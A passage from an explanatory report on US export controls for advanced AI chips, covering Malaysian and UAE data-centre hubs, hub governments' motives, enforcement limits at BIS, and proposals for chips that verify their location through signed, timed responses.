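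In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data centre project guessed that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. A property consultant in Johor, the state with most of the new data centres, was less pessimistic, saying that money had not left the market but that projects that depended on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

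Lenders therefore matter in the AI trade much as banks do in the trade with Russia. A data centre costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so its owner has to borrow, and the lender can fear US measures even if the hub's government doesn't. Pressure on lenders doesn't affect a trader who carries memory chips in a suitcase, because that trader doesn't need a loan.

Chip controls also risk moving business to countries they don't cover. Malaysia became the region's main site for new data centres after the US left it out of the wider licence requirement of October 2023. Cheap land and electricity also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the gap in the rules. Since November 2026, a company that wants to avoid a licence could look to Japan or another country still outside the requirement. This works for an unlisted buyer without Chinese owners, but it would not help a data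 centre serving large Chinese customers, because the remote-access rule applies everywhere.

### The UAE's bargain

The UAE has needed US licences for advanced AI chips since October 2023, and it bargained for them. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, in a deal that included security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

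In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a plan for a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports said that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Approvals came much more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 processors, 7% of that annual figure, if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

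Supporters of such agreements argue that they give the US more control than a ban, because the hub has to keep behaving well to receive the next batch. If thousands of processors went missing from a G42 data centre, the whole programme would be at risk. Critics answer that the hub gains leverage too, because once American companies have invested billions in Abu Dhabi, a US government may be reluctant to stop deliveries over a breach that is hard to prove. No large diversion from these licensed sites has come to light, but they haven't operated long enough for this to settle the argument.

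The bargain covers only AI hardware. Front companies in Dubai keep appearing in US sanctions announcements about Iranian weapons, and the UAE suspended trade with Iran only after missile attacks. A country can therefore be strict about one kind of goods and permissive about another, so little can be inferred about how the UAE treats capacitors from how it treats processors.

### Why hub governments tolerate the trade or restrict it

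Income is the most obvious reason for tolerance. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. In 2021 the sector brought in RM1.25 billion. The 117 approved data centre projects could eventually draw 23,500 megawatts, while the industry puts current capacity at about 1,400 megawatts, half of it serving the Chinese market. A government that drives away Chinese customers therefore gives up future growth as well as current business.

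Malaysian leaders present their policy as ordinary commerce. "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments," Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told reporters in November. In December he ordered two ministers to find out how the US restrictions would affect chipmakers, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He also wants a common position among Southeast Asian states, which would make it harder for the US to deal with them separately.

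Neutrality is commercially valuable to a hub because fully joining one side's controls would remove what made it attractive to the other. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, describes South-east Asia's appeal as a meeting place for American computing and Chinese demand.

*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anwar accepts US conditions on American companies but rejects any that would keep Chinese or other foreign firms from investing in Malaysia and producing for their own markets. He compared the US conditions to those of a Saudi oil investor who wants the oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing. The comparison only partly fits, because Anwar was talking about chips that American companies make in Malaysia, whereas the November rule restricts chips that suppliers send there to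 any buyer without a US parent. It is still unclear whether Malaysia will help enforce US rules against a Chinese-owned data centre.

Russia's neighbours have less choice. Most of Kazakhstan's oil exports cross Russia by pipeline, and many Kyrgyz families depend on wages from relatives who work there. Inspecting every truck bound for Russia would hurt Kyrgyzstan's own traders and might provoke Moscow. Hong Kong's dependence is more direct, since its government follows Beijing's foreign policy.

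The strongest reason for hub governments to tighten controls is fear of losing something only the US can provide. For most hubs in the Russian trade this has been access to dollars, and for Malaysia and the UAE it is also AI chips. The US was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, at about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China. Hub governments rarely say they are giving in to a threat. Malaysia's trade ministry, for example, speaks of a "rules-based trading environment" and says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls.

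These motives help explain why hub governments often cooperate only partially. A government can satisfy the US with a permit rule, a few seizures or a warning to data centres, and leave most of the trade alone. It has less to gain from searching for violations that would embarrass its own companies. Cooperation also depends on lasting pressure, and many hub officials will expect US policy to change, as it did when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and approved H200 sales to China.

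### Whether rules can keep up

A common objection to all these measures is that traders adapt faster than governments, and there is considerable evidence for it. After the invasion of Ukraine, new routes to Russia appeared within two to four months. The EU took 34 months to use its power against a third country for the first time. It had planned to adopt the sanctions package in February 2026, but Hungary and Slovakia delayed it until April.

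BIS has also been slow. It took two and a half years to clarify its licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. It published the clarification, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), on 31 May. By then Megaspeed had bought most of its hardware.

Part of the reason is that BIS has too few staff. It has several hundred employees for the whole US export control system, and only about a dozen officers abroad who check on foreign buyers. As recently as 2025, a single officer covered Southeast Asia. If that officer visited one of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre sites every week, one round would take more than two years, leaving no time for Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam. A short visit can also miss a great deal, as the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests.

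The objection is weaker against measures that make private companies do the checking. The bank order took effect within weeks because thousands of compliance officers began to refuse payments, and the Treasury did not have to inspect warehouses. But banks also refuse lawful business, and smaller banks with no dollar business can ignore the threat.

### Chips that report their location

Some researchers and lawmakers want to automate part of the inspectors' work by having chips help verify their own location. In the most common proposal, each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot read. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

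Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a server can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a server in Johor answers a computer in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer in less than 25 milliseconds. An operator can add a delay to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. A replica server would fail the test because it has no key.

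This check would not stop a smuggler from unplugging the servers and shipping them. An unplugged chip sends no answer, so the check would show that it is missing but not where it went. That would still help BIS, which has few officers. If 500 of a customer's 2,000 servers stopped answering in the same week, BIS would know whom to visit, and the supplier could hold back the next delivery.

The method also has gaps that better engineering would not close. It shows where a chip is, not who is using it, so a Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia would pass the check. Someone who managed to extract a chip's key could answer the check from another location. Chips already sold would need a software update, which a dishonest owner could refuse to install. Buyers may also distrust the feature. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20,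 after US lawmakers called for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors and should not have any.

Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of the act becoming law, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Wen reports that in November 2026 lawmakers were pushing to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, a common way to pass proposals that have stalled on their own. It is uncertain whether the final bill will require location checks.
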